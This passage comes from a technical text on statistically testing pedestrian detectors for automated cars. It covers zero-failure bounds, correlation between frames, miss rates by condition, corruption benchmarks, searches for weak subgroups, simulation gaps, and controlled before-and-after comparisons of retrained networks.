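Some published methods use a normal approximation, which fails when misses are few. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, add an allowance for sampling error to the measured rate m,

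z √(m(1 − m)/N),

where N is the number of test samples and z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. They consider this acceptable for N above 30. But if the test has no failures, m is zero and so is the allowance, and 31 clean samples would "prove" that the network never fails. The exact formula avoids this.

### Why frames are not separate observations

All of these numbers refer to independent units, but neighbouring video frames are not independent. A camera that records 30 frames per second takes 90 images of the same pedestrian in three seconds. If the network misses her in one frame because her coat is the colour of the road, it will probably miss her in the next.

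Fifty-nine such encounters contain 5,310 frames. If the network misses nobody, a tester who treats every frame as a separate trial would claim a miss rate below 0.06%. But if all the frames of an encounter succeed or fail together, the recordings support only the 5% limit, and the tester's limit is almost 90 times too low.

Frames are rarely identical, so the correct figure lies between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle similar clusters by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same encounter. If ρ were 0.5, the 5,310 frames would count as about 117 independent ones, and the limit would be roughly 2.5%. But testers can't estimate ρ from a test in which every frame has the same result, so counting encounters is safer.

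Even encounters may be too small a unit. Pedestrians the car passes on one evening share the same rain, street lighting and dirt on the lens. If the safety case includes a claim about dirty lenses, 59 pedestrians from a single drive are close to one observation, so the tester should count drives rather than encounters.

How strongly errors repeat from frame to frame also affects how dangerous they are. Salay and colleagues describe a car waiting to turn left that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's speed because it locates the vehicle wrongly in several frames. They treat errors caused by rain as independent, whereas errors caused by the vehicle's reflective surface persist in every frame. If each frame had a 10% chance of error and a dangerous turn required five errors in a row, independent errors would produce such a run in one of every 100,000 five-frame sequences, while errors that always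 persist would produce one in every ten.

### From encounters to kilometres

Testers measure collision rates by distance driven. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the chance of none in d kilometres is e^(−λd). Setting this to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives d ≈ 3/λ. Showing that the rate is at most one collision per 3.85 million km therefore requires about 11.6 million collision-free km. If one collision occurs during the test, the required distance rises to about 18.3 million km.

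Testing for rarer events requires far more driving. The American research organisation RAND reports that US roads had 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, and 32,719 deaths, with Americans driving nearly 3 trillion miles a year. By the same formula, an automated fleet would have to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is no higher than this, and about 275 million miles without a death to show the same for its death rate.

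Showing an improvement over human drivers takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites three estimates of the miles needed to validate a lower death rate: 5 billion for a 20% reduction (RAND), 5 billion for 50% (Volvo) and 30 billion for 99.9% (Mobileye). According to the paper, all three rely on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The paper proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes, which requires the upper confidence limit of the automated fleet's death rate to be below the human rate.

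The main difficulty is that the software changes before the test is over, and better statistics can't remove it. The University of York notes in an article on highly automated driving that developers would have to repeat such tests after every change to the system. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) mention a target in EU rules of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour. Showing that a system meets this target would take 30 million hours of driving without an event, or just over ten years for a thousand cars driving eight hours a day.

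Aviation has faced the same problem for longer. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini, used a limit of one accident per billion flying hours. A 2025 post in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* restates the paper's argument that the limited flying before certification can add very little confidence that a system meets such a limit, so most of the confidence has to come from other evidence.

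A developer can realistically collect 299 or even 2,995 pedestrian encounters for each new version of a network. This is a practical reason to set the target for the component, as a safety contract does, but the developer then has to justify the link it assumes between missed pedestrians and collisions.

### Failure rates by condition

The distance formula assumes a constant rate, but a detector's miss rate changes with light and weather. The overall rate is the sum of the rates in each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs:

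P(miss) = Σ P(miss | condition j) × P(condition j).

Suppose 80% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen by day, 15% on dry nights and 5% on wet nights, and the network misses the pedestrian in 2%, 10% and 30% of these encounters respectively. The overall miss rate is 1.6% + 1.5% + 1.5% = 4.6%, which would meet a 5% limit. If the maker then launches the car in a rainier city, where 70% of encounters happen by day, 15% on dry nights and 15% on wet nights, the same network's miss rate rises to 7.4%.

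Salay and colleagues, who worked at the University of Waterloo and the car supplier DENSO, use this calculation in an argument that connects perception errors with crashes. They start from scenarios in which a wrong manoeuvre would cause a crash, such as the left turn across traffic. For each scenario they multiply three quantities: how often the scenario occurs, how often the network then makes a sequence of errors bad enough to cause the wrong manoeuvre, and how often those errors end in a crash. To be cautious, developers can set the last quantity to 1.

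The authors then split the middle quantity by condition:

P(E | S) = Σ P(E | S, Cⱼ) × P(Cⱼ | S).

E is the dangerous sequence of errors, S is the scenario, and Cⱼ is a condition that affects perception, such as rain. The conditions must not overlap, and one of them covers all ordinary cases, so the weights add up to 1. The weights can come from outside the test programme, such as from weather services' data on how often it rains or sales statistics on how many cars are black. Developers can't always reuse a weight across scenarios. For example, rain is more common in scenarios with a slippery road than in driving as a whole.

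For each combination of scenario and condition, testers count only the errors that matter there, such as missed vehicles within 20 metres. Salay and colleagues call these counts risk-aware performance metrics. Unlike mean average precision, each count corresponds to a term in the crash-risk calculation, so the developer can see which condition contributes most to that risk.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured how much an overall rate can hide. They trained a recent detector, YOLOv12-Large, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 varied driving images, and divided its 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day. For each condition they counted detected people r and missed people s, and estimated

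recall = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

Adding these numbers is like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. This keeps the estimate away from 0% or 100% in small samples and hardly changes it in large ones.

| Condition | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
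| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The overall recall of 65% is about right for clear days, too high for rainy nights and far too high for fog at dawn or dusk. It looks very certain because it is calculated from nearly 25,000 people, but only 22 of them are in the fog group, so misses there hardly affect the total.

Herd and colleagues advise developers to improve the network where recall and uncertainty are both low, and to collect more data where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is high. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, which seems too generous to the detector. If the 22 people were independent observations, a detector with 65% recall would find five or fewer of them less than once in 10,000 tests. The result suggests a real weakness in the detector as well as a shortage of data, unless most of the 22 people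 come from a few images.

The data gap is more extreme for trucks. The validation set contains one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A plain calculation gives a recall of 0%. The paper's formula gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which fairly reflects that the true recall is unknown.

Combining the separate estimates for people into a new total again gave a recall of 0.653, but the uncertainty was about 21 times higher. The recall stayed the same because the weights came from the same images. A developer who knows how often the fleet will drive in fog can use weights based on that instead, which is impossible with a single pooled rate. The starting assumption still affects the estimates for small groups. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic raised the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.22 to 0.28. Wrong weather labels are another risk, since a few easy images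 mislabeled "foggy" can noticeably raise a small group's score.

These results should also be filtered the way Feifel and colleagues filtered theirs. The detector missed 35% of labelled people even on clear days, but that figure includes distant and heavily hidden people, so it can't be used to work out how many misses were dangerous. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that failures may cluster in narrower conditions, such as dark clothing at night.

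Finer categories would reveal such clusters, but would soon leave too little data in each category. Hawkins's six scene features for stop signs produced 1,728 combinations. Showing a miss rate of at most 5% in every combination would take about 102,000 independent encounters with no misses. Developers therefore have to merge conditions, and should justify each merger with evidence that the network behaves similarly in the conditions being merged.

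### Unknown causes and unsampled conditions

Even a precise miss rate doesn't identify the cause of the misses. The YOLO detector found fewer people on rainy nights than on clear days, which could be due to the rain, the darkness, a lack of similar training images, or umbrellas changing how people look. Each cause needs a different fix, so a developer who adds rainy images when the problem is darkness may waste a round of development. To tell the causes apart, testers have to change one factor while keeping the others the same.

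A measured rate also provides no information about conditions missing from the sample. Burton and McDermid expect some unknown triggering conditions to remain in any complex automated system, particularly ones that arise from interactions between the system's state and its surroundings. ISO 21448 requires an argument that these conditions are sufficiently rare but, as Burton and McDermid point out, gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit.

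Salay and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the risk from scenarios that an analysis leaves out. An NHTSA catalogue covers the situations behind 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the remaining 0.6% could be a basis for the estimate. They state that this assumes data on crashes caused by humans also apply to automated cars. That assumption is doubtful for a camera network, which can fail to detect a person in plain view for reasons that would never affect a human driver.

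Testers can at least use the zero-failure bound to set an upper limit on how common a condition missing from the test data is. If none of 2,995 independent, representative encounters involves a person in a wheelchair at night, they can conclude with 95% confidence that such people make up at most 0.1% of encounters. The network could still miss every one of them, and a fleet that encounters a million pedestrians a day might encounter up to a thousand such people daily.

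## Tests aimed at one known weakness

A developer can show that a weakness has shrunk only if someone found and measured it before the change. Testers have three main ways to do this: damaging ordinary images in controlled steps, searching test results for groups of people the network often misses, and building artificial scenes in which only one factor changes.

### Damaging images in controlled steps

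Corruption tests began with ImageNet-C, a set of altered photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) published for testing image classifiers. It set the pattern that Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, in which software adds noise, blur, fog or another corruption to clean images at five levels of severity. Other researchers soon applied the method to object detection, and *DRIVE-C* (2026) adapts it to forward-facing car cameras.

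The tester first runs the detector on clean images to get a baseline. Software then applies one corruption at one severity to every image, and the tester runs the same detector again. The labels usually remain valid because nobody in the picture has moved. Repeating this for every corruption and severity produces a grid of scores, which researchers often condense into a single ratio, as in *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025):

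relative performance = mean score on corrupted images / score on clean images.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, ran such a grid for drones that search for missing people. They trained three detectors of different designs on clear images, chose each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and never adjusted it afterwards, since a drone crew can't retune a detector in the middle of a search. Their nine corruptions imitate physical processes. For smoke, they compute each pixel as

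I = J·t + A(1 − t),

where J is the clean pixel, t is the share of light that gets through and A is the colour of the haze. At the highest of their three severities, t averages about 0.25, so three quarters of a typical pixel's value comes from the haze.

Darkening the images reduced detection the most. The table shows the percentage of people each detector found in drone footage of actors playing injured or lost people, with 95% intervals for the darkened images.

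| Images | Light remaining | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 87.9 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| Severity 1 | 33% | 41.9 (38.9 to 45.2) | 26.0 (23.3 to 28.8) | 18.4 (15.7 to 21.2) |
| Severity 2 | 13% | 7.7 (6.0 to 9.4) | 1.3 (0.7 to 1.9) | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.2) |
| Severity 3 | 4.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold chosen on clean images might be too strict for dark ones, so the authors also calculated mean average precision, which covers all thresholds. For YOLOv11, this score fell from 0.928 on clean images to 0.000 at severity 3, so a lower threshold would not have recovered the missing detections.

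The authors give the interval at severity 3 as 0 to 0. They calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test images, and if no image contains a detection, no sample can contain one. Applying the zero-failure bound for miss rates to detections gives an upper limit of about 0.3% for 1,097 independent people. The true limit is higher, because people in neighbouring video frames are not independent observations.

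YOLOv11 still found 86% of people in the strongest artificial rain. Its average across all nine corruptions at the highest severity was 36%, which doesn't show how well it handles rain or darkness specifically. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which compares 61 detectors, reports each detector's worst score across all corruptions instead of an average. These scores were very low, mainly because the detectors failed almost completely on some kinds of simulated motion blur and fog.

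Even a corruption called "low light" changes several things at once. The software darkens the image, adds sensor noise and tints the image blue, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani don't yet know which of these changes makes the detectors fail. Fixing the weakness would require knowing which, because noise and darkness may need different remedies.

Severity levels are also hard to compare. Becker and colleagues measured how much common corruptions change an image. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls by 10 decibels when the mean squared error of the pixels grows tenfold. The mildest fog scored 13.9 decibels and the strongest Gaussian blur 20.8, so the fog was the larger change by this measure. By a learned measure of perceptual difference, the blur was larger. In another set of 24 distortions, the signal-to-noise ratio showed no change at any level for five, so a detector could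 pass those without being robust. Testers should therefore report a physical quantity, such as the share of light remaining, and look at the altered images before trusting the scores.

The effect of blur also depends on the size of the people in the image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled motion blur to the size of the image, so the strongest blur was 100 pixels long in their large wilderness photographs and 16 pixels long in the smaller video frames. Most people were a similar size in pixels in both. YOLOv11 found 0.3% of the people in the photographs and 48% in the video frames, but this difference is weak evidence of how blur affects detection from different heights. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of crowd-counting networks, scales its corruptions to the typical spacing between heads in each image. Testers of pedestrian detectors could scale corruptions to the pedestrian's height.

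### Checking against real weather

Recordings made in real bad weather avoid doubts about whether artificial fog is realistic, but other things tend to change along with the weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night images. Average precision for detecting people fell by 35% to 49% at night, depending on the detector.

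The bad-weather images came from a different dataset, ACDC, so darkness may not account for the whole drop. All five detectors scored higher on buses in fog than on buses in clear weather, and fog is unlikely to make buses easier to see. The ACDC buses may have been easier to detect for some other reason, or the result may be due to chance, since the fog images contain only 23 buses. Testers can avoid much of this problem by recording the same streets by day and by night with the same camera.

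Vinaykumar and Kamasani had the same difficulty when they tried YOLOv11 on 300 real night images from another drone dataset. The model found 2 of 759 people, which fits the result on darkened images. But the night images showed city scenes, unlike the training footage, and the authors had no daytime images of the same places for comparison.

Artificial corruptions seem to rank networks in roughly the right order. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between networks' accuracy on artificial corruptions and in real adverse conditions. These networks label every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. The correlations don't show that a network loses the same amount of accuracy in both settings, or that training it on artificial fog helps in real fog.

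### Searching for groups with many errors

A corruption test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to imitate. Testers can also start from the network's errors and look for what the people it failed to detect have in common.

Burton and colleagues found their poorly detected cyclists this way, using visual analytics, software for exploring data through linked tables and plots. Their table lists each pedestrian's size, position and detection score, along with properties of the whole image such as brightness. On a plot of size against score, the analyst draws a box around the large pedestrians with poor scores, and the software displays the corresponding images, including the ones of cyclists.

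At this stage the analyst has looked only at people with poor scores. If 6 of the 20 people in the box are cyclists, but cyclists also make up 30% of all large pedestrians in the dataset, then the network has no particular trouble with cyclists. Labelling errors could also explain the poor scores. If annotators included the bicycle in the outline of the person, a network that correctly marked only the rider would get a poor score. To test both explanations, the analyst has to find all the cyclists in the data, check their labels and compare their scores with those of people on foot who are equally tall in the image.

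In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) automated the search for weaknesses. They began with a list of attributes that matter for safety, such as age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. They cut each pedestrian out of the image and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to fill in attributes missing from the dataset's labels. They then recorded whether the network under test had detected that pedestrian. A search algorithm examined every attribute and every pair of attributes, and ranked the resulting groups by size and error rate. In most experiments, they kept only groups with an error rate at least 1.5 times the average.

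On BDD100K, a Faster R-CNN detector missed about 6% of pedestrians overall but an estimated 22% in the worst of its five top-ranked groups, which contained 14% of the pedestrians. On Cityscapes, a set of street images, another network had an error rate of about 1.5% overall and 10% in a group containing 9% of the pedestrians. For both networks, the descriptions of the weak groups repeatedly included occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour. The data excluded pedestrians who were small in the image, so distance is unlikely to explain these results.

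CLIP sometimes assigns the wrong attribute, which makes weak groups look better than they are. Suppose a network misses 20% of people in dark clothes and 5% of everyone else. If 80% of the people CLIP labels "dark" really wear dark clothes, the miss rate in that group appears to be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. If 90% of the people CLIP labels "not dark" are labelled correctly, their miss rate appears to be 6.5%. The authors check 60 examples of each attribute by hand to estimate these two shares, q₁ and q₀, and then correct the observed error rates e₁ and e₀:

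true error rate = (e₁q₀ − e₀(1 − q₁)) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

In this example the formula gives (0.153 − 0.013)/0.7 = 20%, which is the correct rate. It assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the network under test, which is doubtful because a blurred or half-hidden person can cause both to fail. The authors also tried the method on photographs of faces with known attributes. For people with a hat and no beard, the observed error rate was 33%, the corrected rate was 69% and the true rate was 51%. The correction showed that the weakness was more serious than the observed rate suggested, but it overestimated the true rate, so a safety case shouldn't use a corrected figure as a measured failure rate.

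### Chance findings and fresh samples

A search through many groups will also turn up some that look weak only by chance. Nine yes-or-no attributes define 162 groups, 18 from single attributes and 144 from pairs. Suppose a network's true miss rate is 10% in every group, so none is weak, and the test data has 50 people per group. If the search flags any group with at least 1.5 times the average miss rate, a group needs at least eight misses to be flagged. Each group has about a 12% chance of this, so the search would flag about 20 of the 162. With 500 people per group, it would probably flag none.

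A tester can apply a stricter rule, for example by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by 162. This reduces false discoveries but also misses more real weaknesses in small groups, and it doesn't correct the measured size of a weakness. The top-ranked group is probably there partly because of bad luck, so its measured error rate tends to be too high. If a developer used that rate as the "before" figure, a useless fix could appear to work because the rate would tend to fall on a retest anyway.

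Testing the group again on a fresh sample solves both problems. The tester writes down the definition of the group and the result that would confirm the weakness before collecting new recordings from other streets and days. For example, the suspected group might be cyclists, in a network that misses 10% of people in general. If the new sample contains 100 independent encounters with cyclists, and they are no harder to detect than anyone else, the network would miss 16 or more of them only about 4% of the time. If it really misses 20% of cyclists, it would miss at least 16 about 87% of the time. Sixteen misses is therefore a reasonable threshold for confirming the weakness, and the miss rate to report is the one from the new sample.

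### Simulated scenes that change one factor

Road recordings almost never show the same man crossing the same street in a pale coat and then in a dark one. A simulator can easily produce both. The tester keeps the road, the traffic and the camera position fixed and renders the scene repeatedly, changing only the coat. If the network detects the man at 40 metres in the pale coat but only at 15 metres in the dark one, the coat caused the difference, at least in the simulator.

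A result from simulated images may not hold for a real camera. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain for testing automated cars, says testers must be able to measure the gap between simulated and real conditions and know whether it affects the test's conclusions. Realistic-looking rain isn't enough to show whether the gap affects the conclusions. *CrowdCC* keeps selected image statistics of its artificial rain and snow within the range found in real bad weather, but acknowledges that this doesn't show whether robustness results carry over. Simulators can also give different results when testers repeat the same scene, as *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out, so a single failed run may be weak evidence.

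Testers can compare real and simulated images more directly by pairing each real image with a simulated copy. Virtual KITTI 2, for example, contains artificial versions of real driving sequences, with the camera following the same path frame by frame. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses these pairs to study how unchanged driving networks respond to each version. In *Instance Performance Difference*, Chen and Negrut (2024) pair real and artificial images of individual objects, here rocks in lunar landscapes, and compare how well a detector handles the two images of each rock.

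*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compares an AI system's results on simulated and real images. The researchers generated scenes of car interiors and rebuilt some of them in a real vehicle, which gave them 53 pairs of images. They ran the same system on both images in each pair and counted an agreement when it was right about a feature in both or wrong in both, which happened for 89% of the features. They conclude that simulation is good enough for early testing, which seems fair. However, the result is of little use for judging simulations of pedestrians at night, and an agreement rate can be high even when most simulated failures are false alarms.

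Suppose testers compare 100 features in simulation and in reality. The system is right in both for 85 of them, wrong in both for 4, wrong only in simulation for 8 and wrong only in reality for 3. Agreement is 89%, but only 4 of the 12 simulated failures also occurred in reality. For a safety case, that share matters more than the agreement rate.

A simulated failure can count as evidence about a real camera once testers have shown that the network performs about equally well on ordinary real scenes and simulated copies of them, that changing the factor lowers its performance similarly in both, and that most simulated failures also occur in reality. The scene must also be possible within the operational design domain. If the developer can't do all this, a simulated failure is still worth investigating, and testers can re-create the scene on a test track. A simulated success deserves less trust,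 because the simulator may leave out the glare or dirt that would make the real camera fail.

### Heat maps and concepts as clues to a cause

Developers use explanation methods to find out why a network fails to detect a person. Some methods produce a heat map by tracing the calculation back through the network, and others cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. Concept-based analysis looks for a concept, such as a human head, in the network's internal values. Testers collect images with and without a head and look for a pattern in those values that distinguishes the two sets. They can then check whether the pattern appears in new images.

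Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, gives an example of using such a pattern. Wherever the network internally recognises a head, it should also report a person. If it recognises the head but misses the pedestrian, the head was probably clear enough in the image, and the mistake lies in what the network did with it. That would suggest a different remedy than if the network had never recognised the head.

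Suppose a network misses many people standing behind parked cars, and the heat maps for people it does detect are brightest around the legs. The developer may suspect that the network relies on legs to detect people. To test this, they can take images of people the network normally detects and cover the legs in one copy and an equally large part of the torso in another. If covering the legs causes far more misses, the hypothesis is well supported, and adding training images of people with hidden legs is a sensible fix.

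If the heat maps cover the whole body after retraining, this is weak evidence that the problem has gone. The network may use the whole body when all of it is visible and still miss people whose legs are hidden. Each heat map also explains only one image, so developers can easily pick examples that look right. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that such methods don't identify weaknesses across a whole dataset and may give results that are neither robust nor consistent.

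Schwalbe sets three conditions for a method that produces evidence: it must measure what the claim requires, people must know that it works, and the team must apply it correctly. If the claim is that the network now detects people behind parked cars, a count of the remaining misses meets the first condition, but a heat map does not.

### What the test should leave on record

A test record has to be precise enough for another team to repeat the measurement after the fix. For each condition, Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend reporting the share of people found at the threshold used in operation, a score that doesn't depend on the threshold, and the precision. They include precision because glare, for example, can also cause many false detections. For blur and rain, they add the sizes of the images and the people in them. The following record, invented for the night example, includes what a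 later comparison would need.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Weakness | Network version 1, at a confidence threshold of 0.4, doesn't detect a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop from 50 km/h |
| Triggering condition | Dark clothing on a dry, unlit road, with dipped headlamps and a clean lens |
| Size | 60 misses in 300 independent encounters, or 20% (95% interval: about 16% to 25%) |
| Comparison | 6 misses in 300 encounters on the same streets by day, or 2% (about 1% to 4%) |
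| How the team found it | A search of 162 groups, followed by the fresh recordings that supplied the figures above |
| Reserved data | 400 more encounters under the same triggering condition, on other streets, held by a separate test team |

The test team should reserve the recordings before anyone starts work on the fix. Developers should not see any of them, including the images of people the network missed, because even a few of those images could influence which training data they collect. The test team should also log every use of the recordings, so that an assessor can tell whether the network passed on the first attempt or the tenth.

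## Before-and-after comparisons of a changed model

Once testers have measured a weakness and set aside fresh recordings, the developer can try to reduce it by collecting more training data, augmenting the existing data with altered copies of its images, changing the loss function to penalize certain mistakes more heavily, or changing the architecture (the type and arrangement of the network's layers). These design-time mitigations all involve retraining, which can alter every parameter in the network. The developer therefore can't confine the change to how the network handles pedestrians at night, and testers have to look for new mistakes as well as the hoped-for improvement.

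### Terms to fix before the trial

In the night example, the developer adds several thousand night images and retrains the network. Before anyone runs the new version on the reserved recordings, the test team writes down what it will measure and how large the reduction has to be. It might measure the share of night encounters in which the network misses the pedestrian or detects them too late for the car to stop. Suppose the team requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the reduction in that share to lie above 2 percentage points.

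The team also has to decide how to set the confidence thresholds. The old network ran at 0.4, but retraining can shift all of a network's scores. If the new network gives higher scores to everything, it will miss fewer people at 0.4 but also produce more false detections. A fairer method is to choose each network's threshold on recordings separate from the test recordings, so that both networks produce the same number of false detections per hour, and then keep the thresholds fixed for the test.

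Both networks should process the same encounters. This is easy for a detector, because its outputs don't change what the camera saw, so software can replay one recording to any number of networks. If each version were tested on a separate drive, one drive might include more people in dark coats.

### Comparing two networks on the same encounters

Suppose the team replays 1,000 night encounters of all kinds. The old network misses 120 pedestrians and the new one misses 80.

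| | New network detects | New network misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network detects | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| Old network misses | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new network fixed 60 misses and introduced 20. The same totals could have come from anything between 40 fixed with none introduced and 120 fixed with 80 introduced. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* that testers comparing one network on clean and altered images have to keep the results for each image to know which correct answers became wrong.

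The usual test for paired results like these is McNemar's, which dates from 1947. It ignores the 920 encounters on which the networks agree. If neither network were better, each of the other 80 would be equally likely to go either way, and testers would expect about 40 fixed and 40 new misses. With b fixed and c new misses, the statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c) = (60 − 20)²/(60 + 20) = 20.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5% of trials, and a value of 20 or more about eight times in a million. If the encounters are independent, the new network almost certainly misses fewer people in encounters like these.

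The size of the reduction matters more than the statistic. The estimate is (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = 4.0 ± 1.7 points,

or about 2.3 to 5.7 points. Had the team tested each network on its own 1,000 encounters, the interval would have been about 1.4 to 6.6, and each network would have needed about 2,300 encounters to match the paired result.

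The trial narrowly meets the 2-point requirement, partly by luck. If the true reduction is 4 points and the networks disagree on 8% of encounters, a test of 1,000 encounters has about a 62% chance of meeting it. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 2,060 encounters. A 90% chance of showing any reduction at all would take only about 520.

All these figures assume that the encounters are independent. If the 1,000 came from 50 drives with 20 encounters each, the new network might fix several misses in one drive for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.1 between the changes within a drive, the cluster formula for video frames makes the variance 2.9 times as large, and the interval widens to about 1.0 to 7.0 points. The evidence of a reduction is still good, but the trial no longer meets the requirement. Since nobody knows the correlation beforehand, the team can instead draw 50 drives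 at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculate the reduction. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval that accounts for the grouping of encounters by drive.

The reduction may also be too small. The new network still misses 8% of pedestrians (interval about 6.4% to 9.9%, if encounters are independent), which is above the safety contract's limit of 5%. To meet that limit, the monitor would have to catch at least three in eight of the remaining misses. If it can't, the network isn't ready, even though the mitigation reduced the misses.

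### Why the trial needs a control

Checking whether the new network handles the cases that the old one got wrong is a badly biased test of a mitigation.

Whether a network detects a borderline pedestrian depends partly on chance in training. Suppose that every version of the network misses 60 of the 1,000 encounters, and that another 120 are borderline, with each version having an even chance of missing each one. The old network then misses about 60 + 60 = 120. If the developer retrains it without any mitigation, the retrained copy will detect about 30 of the 60 borderline cases that the old network missed, and miss about 30 that the old network detected. The total is still about 120, but a tester who looks only at the old failures will see about 30 of them fixed.

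This is regression to the mean, in which cases selected for a bad result tend to give a better one next time, even without an intervention. To account for it, the comparison needs a control, a network retrained in the same way but without the mitigation. The table continues the invented example.

| Network | Misses in all 1,000 encounters | Old misses fixed | New misses | Apparent reduction on the 120 old failures |
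|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 120 | – | – | – |
| Control, retrained without night images | 120 | 30 | 30 | 25% |
| Retrained with night images | 80 | 60 | 20 | 50% |

The true reduction is a third, from 120 to 80. Testing only on the old failures would have shown a reduction of a half, and a reduction of a quarter for the control, which had not improved.

Real networks behave much like this. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same image classifier twice on the same data. The first version got 30.24% of the test images wrong and the second 30.29%. From their figures, the second version corrected about 21% of the first one's mistakes but made slightly more new mistakes than it corrected.

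The public test set ImageNet-A shows the effect on a larger scale. It consists of photographs that one classifier, a ResNet-50, had got wrong. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested other networks on it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on the ordinary test set came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Later networks appeared to overcome a serious weakness very quickly, largely because the images had been selected for being hard for an older design.

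A random sample of encounters, such as the 1,000 here, avoids the selection bias, but the trial still needs a control network because retraining usually changes more than one thing. The developer may have trained for longer or updated the software, and adding night images also increases the total number of images. The control should therefore train for as long as the new network and on the same number of extra images, all of ordinary daytime scenes. If this control missed 105 pedestrians, the night images would account for only 25 of the 40 avoided misses.

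Researchers vary in how carefully they compare a model before and after a change. For *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026), researchers corrected the labels in sets of farm images, retrained the same YOLO detector with the same settings, and compared the versions on one fixed validation set. The data was therefore the only thing they deliberately changed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), on models that control robots, has a stronger control, a model trained on the same augmented images as the new one but with the old objective. The control did worse in all four categories of visual change, so the images alone can't explain the gain. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) reports the control's gain beside the method's. Averaged over six classifiers and 30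 combinations of corruption and severity, the method added 1.94 points of accuracy and the control added 0.24, leaving 1.70 points that the control doesn't account for.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) compares a classifier before and after extra training on a mixture of artificial and ordinary images. After the extra training, the classifier did better on a set of real, unusual images, without a significant loss on ordinary ones. Some of that gain could come from training for longer rather than from the artificial images. A copy trained further on ordinary images alone would have shown whether it did.

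### Repeating the training

Training begins with random parameter values and presents the images in random order. The software generates both from a number called the seed, so two runs with different seeds give different networks even when the developer changes nothing else.

The test a developer needs depends on the claim. A paired test of two networks is enough to support the claim that the one now in the car misses fewer people than the last one. To support the claim that training on night images reduces misses, and will do so again after the next retraining, the developer has to train several networks with those images and several without.

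For *Order Matters* (2026), researchers trained four detectors three times each on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.06 to 0.15 points of average precision, well below the improvements of 0.4 to 1.1 points that they wanted to demonstrate. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports a larger spread, 0.82 points over five runs on the street images of Cityscapes. Both scores average over several classes of object, so a miss rate for one kind of pedestrian at night, which depends on far fewer objects, will usually vary more. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) tried up to 10,000 random seeds on a set of small images and concluded that the variance was modest, but that runs much better or worse than average were easy to find.

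Suppose the developer trains five pairs of networks, each pair sharing a seed, and the night images lower the miss rate by 4.0, 2.5, 5.1, 3.2 and 3.7 points. The mean is 3.7 and the standard deviation about 0.97. With five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 3.7 ± 1.2 points. This is decent evidence that the images generally lower the miss rate.

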